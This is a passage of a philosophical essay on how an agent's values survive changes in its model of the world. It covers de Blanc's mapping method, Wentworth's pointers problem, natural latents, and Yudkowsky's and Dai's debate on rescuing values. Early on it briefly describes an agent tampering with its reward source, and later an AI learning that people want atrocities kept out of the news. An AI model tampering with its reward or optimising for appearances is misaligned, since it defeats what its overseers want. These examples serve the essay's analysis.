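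The agent would avoid this problem if its goal concerned only its own sensations, because its sensors stay the same when its theories change. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an ideal agent, has a goal of this kind, since it always tries to maximise a reward signal. De Blanc grants that humans and other animals learn partly in a similar way, but he rejects the solution because people build agents to change the world, and a reward signal is only a stand-in for the changes they want. An agent that cared only about the signal might tamper with whatever sends it, just as one that cared only about a thermometer reading could hold a match under the bulb. In effect, de Blanc takes the world-state view of what an agent's goals should be about.

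He therefore needs a way to connect an old model of the world, *O*₀, to a new one, *O*₁. Each has a finite number of states, which the agent can't observe directly. At each step, the agent acts, the world enters a state, and the agent gets a sensation that depends on that state. Each model specifies how probable each state and sensation is.

The agent's utility function *U* accepts only states of *O*₀. So de Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each state of *O*₁ back to the states of *O*₀ that it most resembles. The map is probabilistic, so it might send a new state to one old state with a probability of 0.7 and to another with a probability of 0.3. The utility of a new state *y* is the average utility of the old states, weighted by these probabilities:

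*U*′(*y*) = Σ φ(*x* | *y*) × *U*(*x*), summed over all old states *x*.

De Blanc writes this as *U* ∘ φ, which means applying φ first and then *U*. The difficulty is in choosing φ, and he sets three requirements for it:

1. φ should depend only on the structure of the two models, and not on what anyone calls their states.
2. If the two models have exactly the same structure, φ should match them state for state.
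3. If the two models have nearly the same structure, φ should be nearly such a match.

De Blanc admits that an agent would have no need to switch models if its two models had exactly the same structure. But he expects models of the same reality to resemble that reality, and therefore each other, so near matches should be common.

To measure how good a match is, he asks how well each model can simulate the other. He adds a second map, φ⁻¹, that takes old states to new ones, though it need not exactly reverse φ. Suppose the agent wants to predict what a step to the right will do in the new model. It could translate its present state into the old model, use that model to predict the result, and translate the result back. If the maps are good, this prediction will be close to the one the new model makes directly. The same should be true in the other direction, and the two models should also predict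 similar sensations.

De Blanc measures the gap between two predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *p* is the correct set of probabilities and *q* the approximation, it is

*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*ᵢ × log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ).

This equals zero when the two agree, and it becomes very large when *q* gives a tiny probability to something that *p* says will probably happen. Let *T*ᵃ be the table of probabilities for moving between states when the agent takes action *a*, and let *A* be the table of probabilities for its sensations. The best pair of maps makes this total as small as possible:

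Σ *D*(*T*₁ᵃ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ᵃφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σ *D*(*T*₀ᵃ ‖ φ*T*₁ᵃφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹),

where both sums run over all the actions. (The formula printed in de Blanc's paper has an extra map in each term for sensations, which makes the sizes of the tables incompatible. The version here follows his explanation in words.)

### The corridor

De Blanc tries the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and if it tries to walk past an end, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to be at the right end, so *U* is 1 for place 4 and 0 for the others. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

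His program started from random maps and improved them by small changes. This method can get stuck on a map that no small change improves, so he ran it ten times and kept the best result. The table shows the map φ and the utilities that follow from it. The last column is for another agent, which he didn't consider. It likes to be as far to the right as possible, so it gives the four old places utilities of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1.

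| New place | Corresponding old place | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if every step to the right counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about a half each | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The right end keeps its utility of 1 because the agent sees the right end at new place 5, and old place 4 is the only old place where it would see that. If φ sent new place 5 to old place 4 with probability 0.9, the translated prediction would give the agent a 10 percent chance of seeing something else, and the error would increase by log(1/0.9), or about 0.1. So the best map puts all of new place 5's weight on old place 4. New place 4 gets none of that utility, because the agent can't see an end from there.

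De Blanc considers whether the agent should instead stop one step short of the right end, since the corridor is longer than it expected. He finds this less plausible, and his map is consistent with that judgment.

He also observes that translating into the other model and back nearly recovers the original information, which is true at the ends of the corridor but not in the middle. If we translate new place 3 into the old model and back, it comes back as itself with probability only 0.28, and as each of its neighbours with probability about 0.36. This doesn't matter to the agent, which has no interest in the middle of the corridor, but it would matter to an agent that wanted to stand exactly halfway.

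De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It takes too much computation for large models and doesn't work if the agent's sensors change. He suggests that programmers might list many possible models and have a program translate the goal into all of them before turning the agent on. That would prepare the agent only for discoveries of a kind the programmers had foreseen.

A more basic limitation is that the error depends only on how well the models predict each other. Suppose a husband's old and new models of his marriage contain the same two states, one in which his wife is faithful and one in which she isn't. Nothing he could do or see would tell him which he is in. Matching each state to its counterpart gives an error of zero, but so does swapping them, because the states' names don't affect the error. If the program swapped them, he would end up wanting his wife to deceive him. Most real models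 include some way to reveal the difference, such as hiring a detective, but the method still gives the least guidance about well-hidden facts, which are the ones that goals about sensations leave out.

### Ten positions become a hundred

One reader of the paper liked its premise but thought that *U*(φ(*x*)) was probably not what an agent would want. A robot might think its world is a line with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9. Its utility equals its position, so it wants to get to the far end. Then its eyesight improves and it finds that there are a hundred positions, numbered 0 to 99. The natural map divides the new position by ten and rounds down, so new positions 0 to 9 correspond to old position 0, 10 to 19 to old position 1, and so on.

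The translated utility rises in steps: it is 1 everywhere from 10 to 19 and jumps to 2 at 20. At position 90 the robot is already on the highest step, so it has no reason to go on to 99, although it was supposed to want to get to the end. The reader compared this to aliasing, the jagged edge a computer produces when it draws a slanted line with large pixels, and thought the robot should have a smooth function such as *x*/10.

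His remedy first requires the new utilities of all the positions that correspond to an old position to average out to its old utility. Many functions satisfy this constraint, including the staircase. The function *x*/10 doesn't, because its average over positions 0 to 9 is 0.45 when it should be 0, but subtracting 0.45 everywhere fixes this without changing which positions the robot prefers. The robot also needs a prior, a ranking of utility functions by how plausible they are before it applies the constraint. It then picks the most plausible function that satisfies the constraint.

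The prior expresses the robot's meta-preferences, which are its preferences about which preferences to have or how to revise them. The reader suggested favouring functions that give similar utilities to states that are easy to reach from one another, that treat symmetrical situations alike, and that a short, fast program can compute. In the example of the line, a prior that favours smooth functions would favour the slope over the staircase.

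But he did not think mathematics could supply all the meta-preferences a robot needs. Suppose a robot prefers a certain amount of some resource to a 50 percent chance of twice as much, and later discovers a second resource. Its old utility function doesn't determine whether it should be equally cautious about the second. Learning that the two resources are interchangeable might help, but otherwise only a meta-preference can settle the question, and he saw no predetermined right choice.

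Meta-preferences can also conflict with each other. He wrote that he knew how to translate his own simple likes and dislikes, such as a taste for sugar and a fear of spiders, into the language of quantum physics, but he kept feeling that the translation was wrong. If that feeling was a preference about his meta-preferences, it is hard to see where the process would stop.

Someone correctly replied that de Blanc's map is probabilistic, so the utilities need not jump. A map could send position 50 to old position 4 with probability 0.45 and to old position 5 with probability 0.55, giving position 50 a utility of 4.55. If the probabilities shifted gradually along the line, the robot would gain a little from every step. The utilities in the last column of the corridor table rise gradually in this way, though not quite evenly, and the middle place gets 0.50.

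It is less clear whether de Blanc's procedure would choose such a map. In the corridor, the agent can't tell the middle places apart by looking, so φ can blend them. If the robot on the line has a sensor that reports which tenth of the line it is in, matching its sensations makes the map more like the staircase again. Somebody who wants a smooth result could require a smooth map, but that requirement is also a meta-preference.

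The probabilities cause another difficulty in Ana's case. After the operation, her friend will still feel pain but not mind it, and φ would have to map this condition partly to "in pain" and partly to "free of pain". De Blanc's method sets the proportions by how well each old state predicts what her friend will do. If he sleeps well, takes the stairs easily and seldom mentions his leg, "free of pain" predicts most of his behaviour, and the translated utility will be high. Ana may agree with the result, but if she cares a great deal about the sensation itself, its small effect on his behaviour is no reason for her to care less.

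The reader who wrote about the line also thought that agents should not have to construct φ, because evidence for a new theory usually suggests how it relates to the old one. When physicists learned from special relativity that nothing travels faster than light, they also got a rule for combining velocities that agrees with the old rule at ordinary speeds. Similarly, neuroscience explains how activity in both the sensory and the affective pathway produces the pain Ana knows. This gives her a map for ordinary cases, but not for a patient in whom one pathway is active without the other.

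### Whether old preferences already apply to the world

None of this translation is necessary if the commenter on Dai's essay was right that Ana's old preference already applies to the world through *u*(*m*(*w*)). The world, *w*, leads to her picture of it, *m*(*w*), which leads to her verdict, *u*(*m*(*w*)). On this view, her preference never becomes undefined, and learning physics only lets her describe these steps in more detail.

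The formula resembles de Blanc's, since *m* also turns states of the world into something that her old utility function accepts. But de Blanc's φ maps a state to the old state most like it, while *m* maps a state to whatever Ana would come to believe in it. If her friend hides his pain well, she will believe that he is free of it, and *u*(*m*(*w*)) will be as high as if he had really recovered. The world-state view is meant to avoid this mistake. The composed function describes her verdicts correctly, but she wanted him to actually be free of pain.

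When challenged to say what *m* could be, the commenter answered that people can describe the process better as they learn more, and that whether they can write it down is a separate question from whether the preference applies. That answer would be fair if the only problem were a lack of detail, but some states of the world produce no picture in the person at all. When Tomasik's dying grandfather said where he wanted his money to go, he had a preference about a time when he would have no beliefs. For any state of the world after his death, *m* gives *u* no input.

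We could say instead that *m* is the picture a person would form if they saw everything relevant. This handles the hidden pain and the dead grandfather, but it makes *m* an idealisation rather than a process in anyone's brain. It also leaves open what to do when someone has all the facts and still doesn't know which of their old words applies. We can see both the marble apple from the same thread and an apple in a virtual reality headset, but looking more closely will not settle whether either counts as an apple.

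A participant who was more optimistic suggested a way to settle such cases. Ask why you care about the thing, and keep asking until you arrive at something that physics can describe in only one sensible way. If several descriptions still seem to fit, you probably haven't asked often enough. Ana might find that she wanted her friend's pain gone because it made him miserable, in which case minding matters and the bare sensation doesn't. (This is close to rewinding, in which a person drops the faulty theory and starts again from the emotion that came before it.)

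Another participant doubted that the questions would always lead to one answer, and offered a comparison with mathematics. Some concepts extend to new cases in an obvious way, as when we go from whole numbers to fractions, but others don't. We can differentiate a function once or twice, but mathematicians have defined differentiating it half a time in several ways, which give different results. The half-derivative of a constant is zero on one standard definition but not on another. Both definitions agree with ordinary calculus wherever it applies, so we can't use it to decide which is right. Ana's old concept of pain may likewise have several extensions that agree on the familiar cases and differ on new ones.

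### Ghosts and ancestors

The researcher John Wentworth states the difficulty in its most general form in *The Pointers Problem*. Models of the world consist mostly of latent variables, which we never observe directly but infer from what we do observe. A tree is a latent variable, because our eyes receive only light, and so is another person's happiness. Wentworth argues that people's values depend on these variables and not on sensations or estimates. For example, you might want someone who went missing ten years ago to be living happily somewhere, even though you will never find out.

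His opening example shows what goes wrong if a helper confuses the variable with the estimate. An AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks the person to rank them. In some of these worlds, a genocide is going on in an obscure country. The person ranks worlds low if news photographs show mass graves, but doesn't notice the killing in the others. The AI could conclude that people want genocides to stay out of the news.

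So the helper should aim at the variable itself. But a variable in someone's model may correspond to nothing in the world. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy, and not merely want to believe that they are, even though there are no ghosts. Wentworth sees a problem with each way of helping this person. A helper who adopts the person's mistaken model will make bad predictions. A helper who uses a better model will find no ghosts in it, so the person's utility function has nothing to apply to. Describing possible actions and asking the person to choose doesn't help much either, since the actions may not fit into the person's model. Wentworth's example is the difficulty of explaining genetic engineering to someone in premodern times.

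The problem also affects Zinke's condition that a preference that *p* is satisfied if and only if *p*. The condition works well when *p* is "my friend has recovered". But when *p* is "the ghosts are happy" and there are no ghosts, it is unclear whether *p* is false, trivially true or neither. Wentworth says that values are defined inside a person's model, and that it is a type error to speak of the world satisfying them. That seems too strong as a general claim, because he also believes that many latent variables correspond to something. An alien with very different ideas could still notice that trees form a repeating pattern and that examining one is a good way to learn about others.

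Several people answered that the ghosts are not really a problem. One said he could want ghosts to be happy if they exist, and that this preference makes sense even to someone who is sure they don't. Another pointed out that most of a person's values have nothing to do with ghosts, so someone who stops believing in ghosts will still protect her family. Both answers are right about a person with a casual interest in ghosts.

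They are less convincing for a person who explains almost everything he values by the happiness of his dead ancestors. Suppose he has always believed he should be honest, work hard and refrain from killing his relatives because his ancestors would be upset otherwise. Then he learns that they no longer exist and can't be upset. He could give up everything he had justified this way. He could keep it all without the justification, or reinterpret "making the ancestors happy" as a figure of speech for living decently. Or he could keep most of it and change his mind only where concern for the ancestors had distorted his judgement. We can probably predict which he would do, but he might not trust his first reaction and might want to think carefully.

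De Blanc's method would give him a strange answer. Suppose that in his old model, contented ancestors bring good harvests and angry ones bring bad harvests, while in the new model, harvests depend on rain. The map that best preserves his predictions matches "rain" with "the ancestors are content", so his translated utility function gives rain the value he used to place on their contentment. That might suit somebody who honoured the ancestors only for the sake of the crops. But if he wanted his grandmother to be happy, the translation leaves out what he cared about, because the method matches concepts by their role in predicting his experience, and her happiness mattered to him for other reasons.

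One response to Wentworth's essay suggests letting people's own beliefs set the standard for a better model. Many psychologists think depression is a group of problems that keep each other going, rather than a single underlying condition. Suppose a helper understands all the connections between these problems but has no separate concept of depression, while the patient can think of it only as one thing. The helper must not simply convince the patient that the depression is gone. But the patient may believe a good psychiatrist can judge how depressed he is better than he can. If so, the helper can serve his preference by using whichever model he would trust to track what he cares about.

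This proposal respects the person who holds the preference, and it explains how people can defer to experts without giving up their own values. Ana already does this when she accepts a pain specialist's opinion over her own impression of her friend's face. But she can no longer defer when the specialist tells her that the answer depends on what she means by pain. The proposal is also unlikely to help the man with the ancestors, because he can hardly regard someone who denies that they exist as an expert on their happiness.

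### When two models share a concept

Even people who never have an ontological crisis must translate between models they hold at the same time. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), any agent smaller than its world needs models at several levels, including one with tables and chairs, and these models don't match perfectly and may contradict each other. People can still talk about tables with physicists, and a theory of translation should explain when such translation will work.

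*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variable mediates between the two parts, meaning that once you know its value, learning about one part tells you nothing more about the other. The paper proves a result about when Alice can be certain that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever variable he uses.

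She can be certain exactly when her variable also has a property called redundancy, which means that either part of the world is enough to work out its value. A variable with both properties is a natural latent. For example, you can find the temperature of a gas in a closed container by measuring any reasonably large portion of the gas. Once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing more about the detailed movements in one portion from those in another portion some distance away.

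In the proof, Bob's variable accounts for the whole connection between the two portions of gas, so it must contain whatever they have in common. Both portions reveal the temperature, so Bob's variable must contain it. The guarantee also requires redundancy. Bob could account for the connection trivially by using a complete description of one portion as his latent variable, and he would then need to be able to work out Alice's variable from that portion alone. He could choose either portion, so each must be enough by itself.

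This means de Blanc's agent that wanted to control the temperature may be able to keep its goal even if its original definition of temperature no longer works. Quantum physics may have no place for atoms as the agent understood them, but the agent can recover temperature from the new theory if that theory agrees with the old one about the portions of gas and explains how they are related.

The result also holds approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol tosses a biased coin, whose bias she doesn't know, 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often. She then repeats this with another 1,000 tosses. The two batches nearly always have the same majority. On average, knowing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, where a bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows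 the exact bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's majority. A person whose model contains only precise biases can therefore translate her rough idea of a coin that mostly lands heads, except when the coin is almost fair.

The conditions are demanding, however. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. The agents must also make the same predictions, but an ontological crisis often begins because a new model makes different ones. For example, an agent that believes the corridor has four places expects to cross it in three steps, but crossing it takes four. So the theorem applies only to the parts of the world that the old model already predicted correctly.

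Ana's concept of pain used to meet the conditions fairly well. One part of the world was what her friend said about his leg, and the other was how he moved. She could usually tell from either one whether he was in pain, and once she knew that, his words did little more to help her predict how he would move. After the operation, he says that his leg still hurts but goes cheerfully up the stairs. His words now indicate pain and his movements indicate none, so the old variable is no longer redundant. She can't count on every good theory of his condition containing something that corresponds to "pain", although a particular theory might.

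Redundancy also fails when he hides his pain, because his words and movements then give no evidence of it. This limits how far natural latents can solve the pointers problem. The theorem covers variables that leave clear evidence in more than one place, but in his essay Wentworth was most concerned with things like the happiness of someone who has disappeared.

A more direct definition of translation appears in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025). An ontology here describes each possible course of events by a list of numbers, one for each feature that the person recognises. Let λ be the person's ontology and λ̂ a richer one. A linear ontology translation is a rule Ψ that calculates each of the person's features as a weighted sum of the richer features, and that gives the right result for every course of events:

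Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) for every ξ.

If such a rule exists, anything the person values as a function of the old features can be expressed exactly in terms of the new ones. Suppose Ana used to rate her friend's pain from 0 to 10, and her new model has separate ratings for the sensation, its unpleasantness and how much he minds it. In every case she had seen, all three equalled her old rating; on a bad day, they were all 6. Any three weights that add up to 1 will reproduce her old ratings exactly, whether she puts all the weight on the sensation, all of it on minding, or divides it equally.

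After the operation, her friend's sensation is 6, its unpleasantness is 1, and he doesn't mind it at all. His pain is still 6 with all the weight on the sensation, 0 with all the weight on minding, and about 2.3 with equal weights. The definition requires a match for every course of events, including this one, but Ana had no old rating for it. Every ordinary ache and injury she remembers would fit all of these weights equally well.

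## Keeping, rebuilding or dropping a value whose object was misunderstood

Translation leaves Ana with many sets of weights that fit her old ratings equally well. Before choosing among them, she might ask why she should keep the old value at all. Pain is more complicated than she thought, and some people stop caring about something after such a discovery. Yudkowsky argues against this response in his essay *Rescuing the utility function*, on the reference website Arbital. He models the rescue of values on "saving the phenomena", the rule that a new scientific theory must still account for the old observations. Astronomers who put the Sun at the centre, for example, still had to explain why it appears to rise every morning. Similarly, he thinks people who adopt a new theory of what things consist of should by default keep valuing what they valued before.

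### Warmth and moving particles

His example is a species that values warmth for its own sake. Its members want the world around them to be warm, much as people want their friends to really be happy. Feeling warm inside a good coat would not satisfy them. Then scientists suggest that heat is the disordered motion of particles. One member pictures a lot of tiny things shaking, feels nothing pleasant however fast they shake, and rejects the theory. The scientists later prove it.

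One possible reaction is despair. On this view there was never any heat, only particles bumping into each other and nerves that fire by mistake when the particles hit them. Yudkowsky recommends feeling about the moving particles as one felt about heat, and he gets there as follows:

1. Feelings respond automatically to a built-in picture of the world, in which warmth is a simple quality. They don't respond automatically to pictures that people learn from physics.
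2. So the fact that imagined particles arouse no warm feeling is not evidence that real ones lack anything that heat had.
3. Heat simply is this motion, and warm water still contains all the heat it ever did.
4. Physics can show what heat consists of, but how to feel about a world in which heat has parts is a separate question.
5. Nobody had reason to expect the lowest level of the world to match a picture people were born with. Valuing only heat that has no parts could only end in disappointment.
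6. Therefore, if X turns out to be made of Y, people should by default feel about Y as they felt about X.

People can't rewire their feelings, so Yudkowsky suggests making a habit of imagining warmth whenever they imagine particles in motion. He denies that this is self-deception, since the warmth really is there.

The third step is easy to accept for heat, because we can picture how shaking molecules might break the bonds that hold ice together, or how fast particles would pass their motion to slow ones. It is even easier for a sock, since a person who pictures threads woven into the shape of a sock already sees a sock. It is much harder for pain. Ana can imagine nerve cells firing without seeing why it should hurt. Yudkowsky accepts that when the connection is hard to picture, the new habit will feel like following an arbitrary rule, but he thinks the argument still applies. That seems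 right if pain is brain activity. Someone who believes that feelings are something extra will reject the third step for pain, and the example of heat gives them no reason to change their mind.

One reader objected that heat as people experience it is basic, and that moving particles are only a model. The reader pointed out that theories change while the built-in picture stays the same. This would reassure anyone who only wanted to feel warm, but Yudkowsky's species also wants places to be warm when nobody is there, so it needs some account of what that means.

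### Why consistency can't decide

Although "There is no such thing as heat" sounds like a statement of physics, Yudkowsky thinks it contains a hidden instruction to feel nothing about a world in which heat is made of moving particles. A thirsty traveller who discovers that a pool in the desert is a mirage corrects a false belief, but he is also disappointed, because he wanted water and found hot air that bends light. A photographer who had come to see mirages would be pleased to learn the same fact. The species that loves warmth has to decide whether moving particles are what it wanted, like the water, or something else, like the hot air, and learning more physics won't settle that.

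This is why Yudkowsky calls rescue a normative claim, one about how people ought to respond. He imagines a confused agent that loves warmth, has learned about particles, and doesn't know how to fit the two together. It could end up with no feelings about warmth and no wish to have any, or it could love moving particles and have no wish to stop. Both outcomes are consistent, so a desire for consistency doesn't favour either. No argument for warmth would move the agent that dropped it, just as no argument for the value of paperclips would move most people. Likewise, the agent that kept warmth wouldn't be persuaded to discard every value whose object has parts.

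Yudkowsky therefore appeals to the judgment of a confused agent, since people are in fact confused. He asks whether ending up valuing nothing seems sensible to someone who hasn't yet adopted any rules. He admits that the "should" in his advice may itself need rescuing, since many people feel that rightness is a basic property of acts and he doesn't believe in such a property. One could call this circular, but he prefers to call it self-consistent, because people favour keeping the idea of "should" both before and after they clarify it. He also thinks it may be lucky that people can't rewrite their own minds, because someone who half believes that warmth is worthless still has the old feelings and can give up the belief.

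This appeal works well against giving up every value at once, but less well against giving up only one. A person who stops caring about warmth can still care about her friends, so she isn't left valuing nothing.

Yudkowsky also suggests imagining that you had always known the truth and that nobody had ever told you to be upset about it. A child who grew up knowing that heat is moving particles would surely still like warm summers. The exercise usefully removes the shock of discovery. But what people take for granted depends on their upbringing as well as on what they knew, and people have grown up taking some terrible things for granted.

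### Going back past a mistake

Suppose the species had first believed that heat was an invisible fluid called caloric, and had concluded that caloric was what made warm things good. Caloric doesn't exist, and if they tried to save this belief by attaching it to the nearest real thing, they might end up valuing electricity. Yudkowsky thinks they would do better to return to the wordless good feeling they had about warmth before they heard of caloric, and attach that feeling to moving particles.

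This is rewinding. It undoes the reasoning that followed the factual mistake and keeps the emotion that came before it. (The map φ in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems* has no way to do this, because it starts from a finished utility function with no record of how the agent acquired it.)

Yudkowsky's real example is the divine command theory, on which an act is good if God wants it. A believer who decides that there is no God could grieve forever over God's absence. She could look for the closest thing to a God and obey that. Or she could rewind, returning to the emotions and intuitions she had before the theory and connecting them to a world without God. A simple agent that had settled on any of these options would not want to change. Yudkowsky expects a confused person to prefer rewinding, because the theory would have to be stretched much further than the emotions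 to fit a godless world.

A reader of Dai's essay on ontological crises thought that someone who derives every duty from the principle that we ought to do what God wants would have no duties left if they stopped believing in God. The reader proposed doing what God would want if God existed, which is no more incoherent than taking any other fictional character as a role model. Dai doubted that anyone's morality depends on a single principle. Religious people often do things they believe God has forbidden, which suggests that God's approval is one of many things they care about. If so, most people who lose their faith won't have to revise their values much, because they can carry on with the rest of what they cared about.

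Rewinding is impossible when the mistake is part of the emotion itself. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who feel from birth that their Hive Queen knows everything and that her commands are right. If they begin to suspect that she doesn't know everything, they have no earlier feeling to return to. They could decide to accept commands from a queen who merely knows a lot, or try to create one who knows as much as possible, but he thinks they would probably just ask the queen.

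He contrasts these cases with Alice, who believes in private property. She has an ordinary human sense of ownership and thinks that effort deserves reward. Her libertarian parents also told her, truthfully, that East Germany did worse economically than West Germany. She came to believe that property should change hands only by consent. Then she realises that property consists of atoms, and that her own body constantly exchanges atoms with an atmosphere that belongs to everybody, which raises the question of whether anyone can own an atom.

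Alice could give up on ownership, or go back and rethink her feelings. She could also say that people can own atoms, and that she owns whichever ones are currently in her body. She can easily keep her theory because it never depended on a false belief about the physical world, such as that objects carry tiny labels naming their owners.

If Alice tried to rewind, she would have trouble knowing where to stop. Her present feelings about ownership come partly from her theory, as Yudkowsky notes. The same must be true of someone who went to church throughout her childhood and now wants to recover the moral feelings she would have had without it.

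### Which moral theories to keep

Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know how far people should rewind. They could keep every explicit moral theory that fits the facts without an enormous stretch, be suspicious of theories they reached by fragile reasoning, or keep only the intuitions they had before any theory. He gives five arguments about how to choose, and they don't all favor the same option.

Rescuing a misunderstood value should leave a person's moral outlook looking as normal as possible. Suppose Alice once thought that certain things were right in some basic, irreducible way, and ignored arguments against private property for that reason. She should now listen to those arguments, but she would be overreacting if she threw out every belief she had ever expressed with the word "should".

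Suppose an adviser is trying to work out what Alice would want on reflection. She probably won't feel helped if he needlessly discards a theory that she cherishes and that rests on no factual error.

However, people are very bad at building moral theories. Yudkowsky argues that most of today's theories are incoherent, evil or both, and that people may choose principles mostly for how strongly they express support for a favoured group. Combining all these theories might produce nothing coherent.

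Some of what people most value in themselves consists of explicit theories, such as the belief that all thinking beings should have rights. People aren't born with that belief, and factual mistakes may have helped them reach it. Yudkowsky notes that Christian theology seems to have been important in the growth of opposition to slavery. If there are no souls, that opposition would have grown partly from the mistaken belief that God created every soul equal and loved them all equally. People who threw out such theories and started again from bare emotion might not arrive at them again.

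The fifth argument is that the right rule may depend on results nobody can yet work out. Combining basic emotions with true facts might produce something selfish and rather angry, with little altruism left. Preserving people's theories might produce a jumble of claims about who is going to hell and why capitalism is bad. Yudkowsky suggests that one person could look at both results and reject whichever was horrifying, but he also gives the obvious objection that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified by a future in which people thought little of a glorious death in battle.

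The slavery case is a serious problem for rewinding. A strict rule would treat the abolitionist like the believer in divine commands, since beliefs about God helped produce both theories. But a person who stops believing in souls can still see that slaves suffer and imagine being one of them, while the divine command theory has no support left once there is nobody to give commands. So it seems better to ask whether a value still depends on a mistake than whether a mistake helped produce it.

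### What inherits the value of relief

The default, that Y inherits the value of X, is easiest to apply when X turns out to be a single thing, Y. Yudkowsky also considers people who had lumped together the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fire, and valued both as "warmth". They might decide that there are two kinds of valuable warmth, or realise that they had never cared about chili in the way they cared about fires. The default doesn't determine which response is right, because there are two candidates for Y.

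Ana's word "pain" could refer to at least three things: the sensation, its unpleasantness, and her friend's minding it. If her original value applies in full to each one, she should still want the sensation gone after it has stopped troubling him. If it applies only to the combination, removing any one of the three would give her everything she wanted.

Ana is also worse off than the people with the chili. They had encountered chili and fire separately, so they could compare their feelings about each, but Ana has no earlier feelings about a sensation that nobody minds.

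Rewinding helps her somewhat. She never held an explicit theory like the caloric theory, but only assumed that the parts always came together. Before she thought about the matter, she winced in sympathy when she saw her friend struggling on the stairs. She was reacting to his distress, which suggests that she cared about how bad the pain was for him. She would have had little reason to wince if his leg had throbbed but he had climbed cheerfully.

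But her sympathy depends on what she can see. If the operation left him as indifferent to injury as people with pain asymbolia are, she would see no distress even while he burned his hand. So the original emotion is useful evidence of what she cared about, but she can't rely on it in conditions where it has never been tested.

### Doubts about rescue

Dai is less confident than Yudkowsky that rescue will work. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Dai notes Yudkowsky's worry that real AI systems in an ontological crisis might do worse than crash, and asks why people should assume that everything will "add up to moral normality" for them. Evolution has no foresight or concern for people's welfare, so it may have left them no better prepared for such a crisis than the coin-collecting robot.

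One reader replied that people do sometimes go out of their minds over nihilism, the view that nothing has value. Another described a crisis after giving up the belief that the universe has meaning. The reader was depressed for about two weeks, then decided that caring about things was simply part of how a human being is built, and the depression ended. The reader now loves life and considers the new outlook an improvement. Yudkowsky recommends this kind of recovery, but this is only one person's account, and it doesn't answer Dai. Trying to carry a value over can be right even if the new world-model sometimes contains nothing suitable to carry it over to.

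Philosophers have also taken the threat of nihilism seriously. In *If Nothing Matters*, Kahane describes a state of mind in which the grandest achievements seem worthless, and connects its most acute form with the rise of science and the decline of religion. In *Don't Stop Believing (Hold onto That Warm Fuzzy Feeling)*, Elliott and Isserow ask whether an ordinary person should accept an offer to learn the truth about moral nihilism. They think she probably shouldn't, given what ordinary people want, but this conclusion doesn't help someone who has already learned the truth.

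Dai also warns, in *Beware Selective Nihilism* (2012), that people may discard their values one at a time because nothing in physics corresponds to them, without noticing that the same reasoning would eliminate all the others. Dai's example is *Timeless Identity*, in which Yudkowsky uses quantum physics to reject the idea that a person's identity lies in particular atoms.

Most people would hesitate to enter a teleporter that scanned their body, destroyed it and built a perfect copy somewhere else. Dai takes this to show that they value physical continuity. They also value psychological continuity, since they wouldn't let anyone alter their brain little by little until they had a very different personality. On Dai's reading, Yudkowsky concluded that it is crazy to keep valuing physical continuity, because it doesn't exist at the level of fundamental physics. But pain and happiness don't exist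 at that level either. People agree about all these things in ordinary cases, disagree about exotic ones, and will probably never find a simple definition of any of them in terms of particles.

Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't dropped anything. He still cared about continuity, but after "the same particles" turned out to be nonsense, he looked for it in patterns or chains of cause and effect, so he thought he had rescued the value. Dai replied that people seem to value several kinds of continuity, so finding a new basis for one doesn't show what should happen to the rest.

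A commenter, Tyrrell McAllister, defended Yudkowsky by distinguishing things that reduce to physics from things that reduce to nothing. Pain may well consist of particles doing something. But if the idea that this is the same particle as before has no meaning in quantum physics, there is nothing there to value, and one can consistently stop valuing sameness of particles while still caring about pain. Dai accepted the distinction but thought Yudkowsky had skipped a step. Yudkowsky had shown that physical continuity is not the persistence of particular particles, but not that it couldn't be something else. Dai seems right, since the discovery that there is no caloric didn't show that there is no heat.

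Several readers also disagreed about whether people value physical continuity at all. One pointed out that *Star Trek*'s writers had seen no problem with teleportation. Carl Shulman answered that viewers take it for a quick way to travel, and would react very differently if the machine slowly burned the traveller to ashes and then grew a copy in a vat. Another reader credited watching *Star Trek* at a very young age with removing any distaste for teleporters, but someone else had watched it too and still had a visceral aversion to the idea. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's exercise of imagining that you had always known the truth, because people with similar upbringings may still feel differently about the same facts.

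Philosophers have a similar, unsettled dispute about personal identity. Parfit argued that a person's existence just consists in a brain, a body and a series of physical and mental events, so personal identity lacks the importance people give it. Mark Johnston replied that this reasoning, if sound, would lead to nihilism, because everything else people care about also consists in simpler events. *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism?* (Hidalgo, 2024) defends a radical version of Parfit's view that Buddhist philosophers developed.

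Dai recommends keeping all apparent values until people understand better how to handle ontological crises in general. Someone who wrongly gives up a value may live without it for so long that they can no longer undo the mistake. Dai's advice is sensible for Ana, who might be tempted to say that the bare sensation never mattered. It is less attractive when keeping the value is expensive, as it is for a man who spends much of his income on offerings to ancestors he no longer believes in.

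His case is hard because his ancestors are not real. Ana's discovery that pain has parts is much less of a threat. As one of Dai's readers said, learning that a valued thing isn't real is worse than learning that it isn't fundamental. People can rescue a value for X only if X consists of some Y. If there is no such Y, they can only rewind or give up.

A comment on *Which values are stable under ontology* suggests that if people have been able to reason about something and learn facts about it, it usually survives the discovery that their definition was faulty or even self-contradictory. A deity that turns out not to exist would be an exception. By this standard, pain should survive even if Dennett was right that the ordinary concept is contradictory, because people reason successfully about pain every day.

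### How values change in practice

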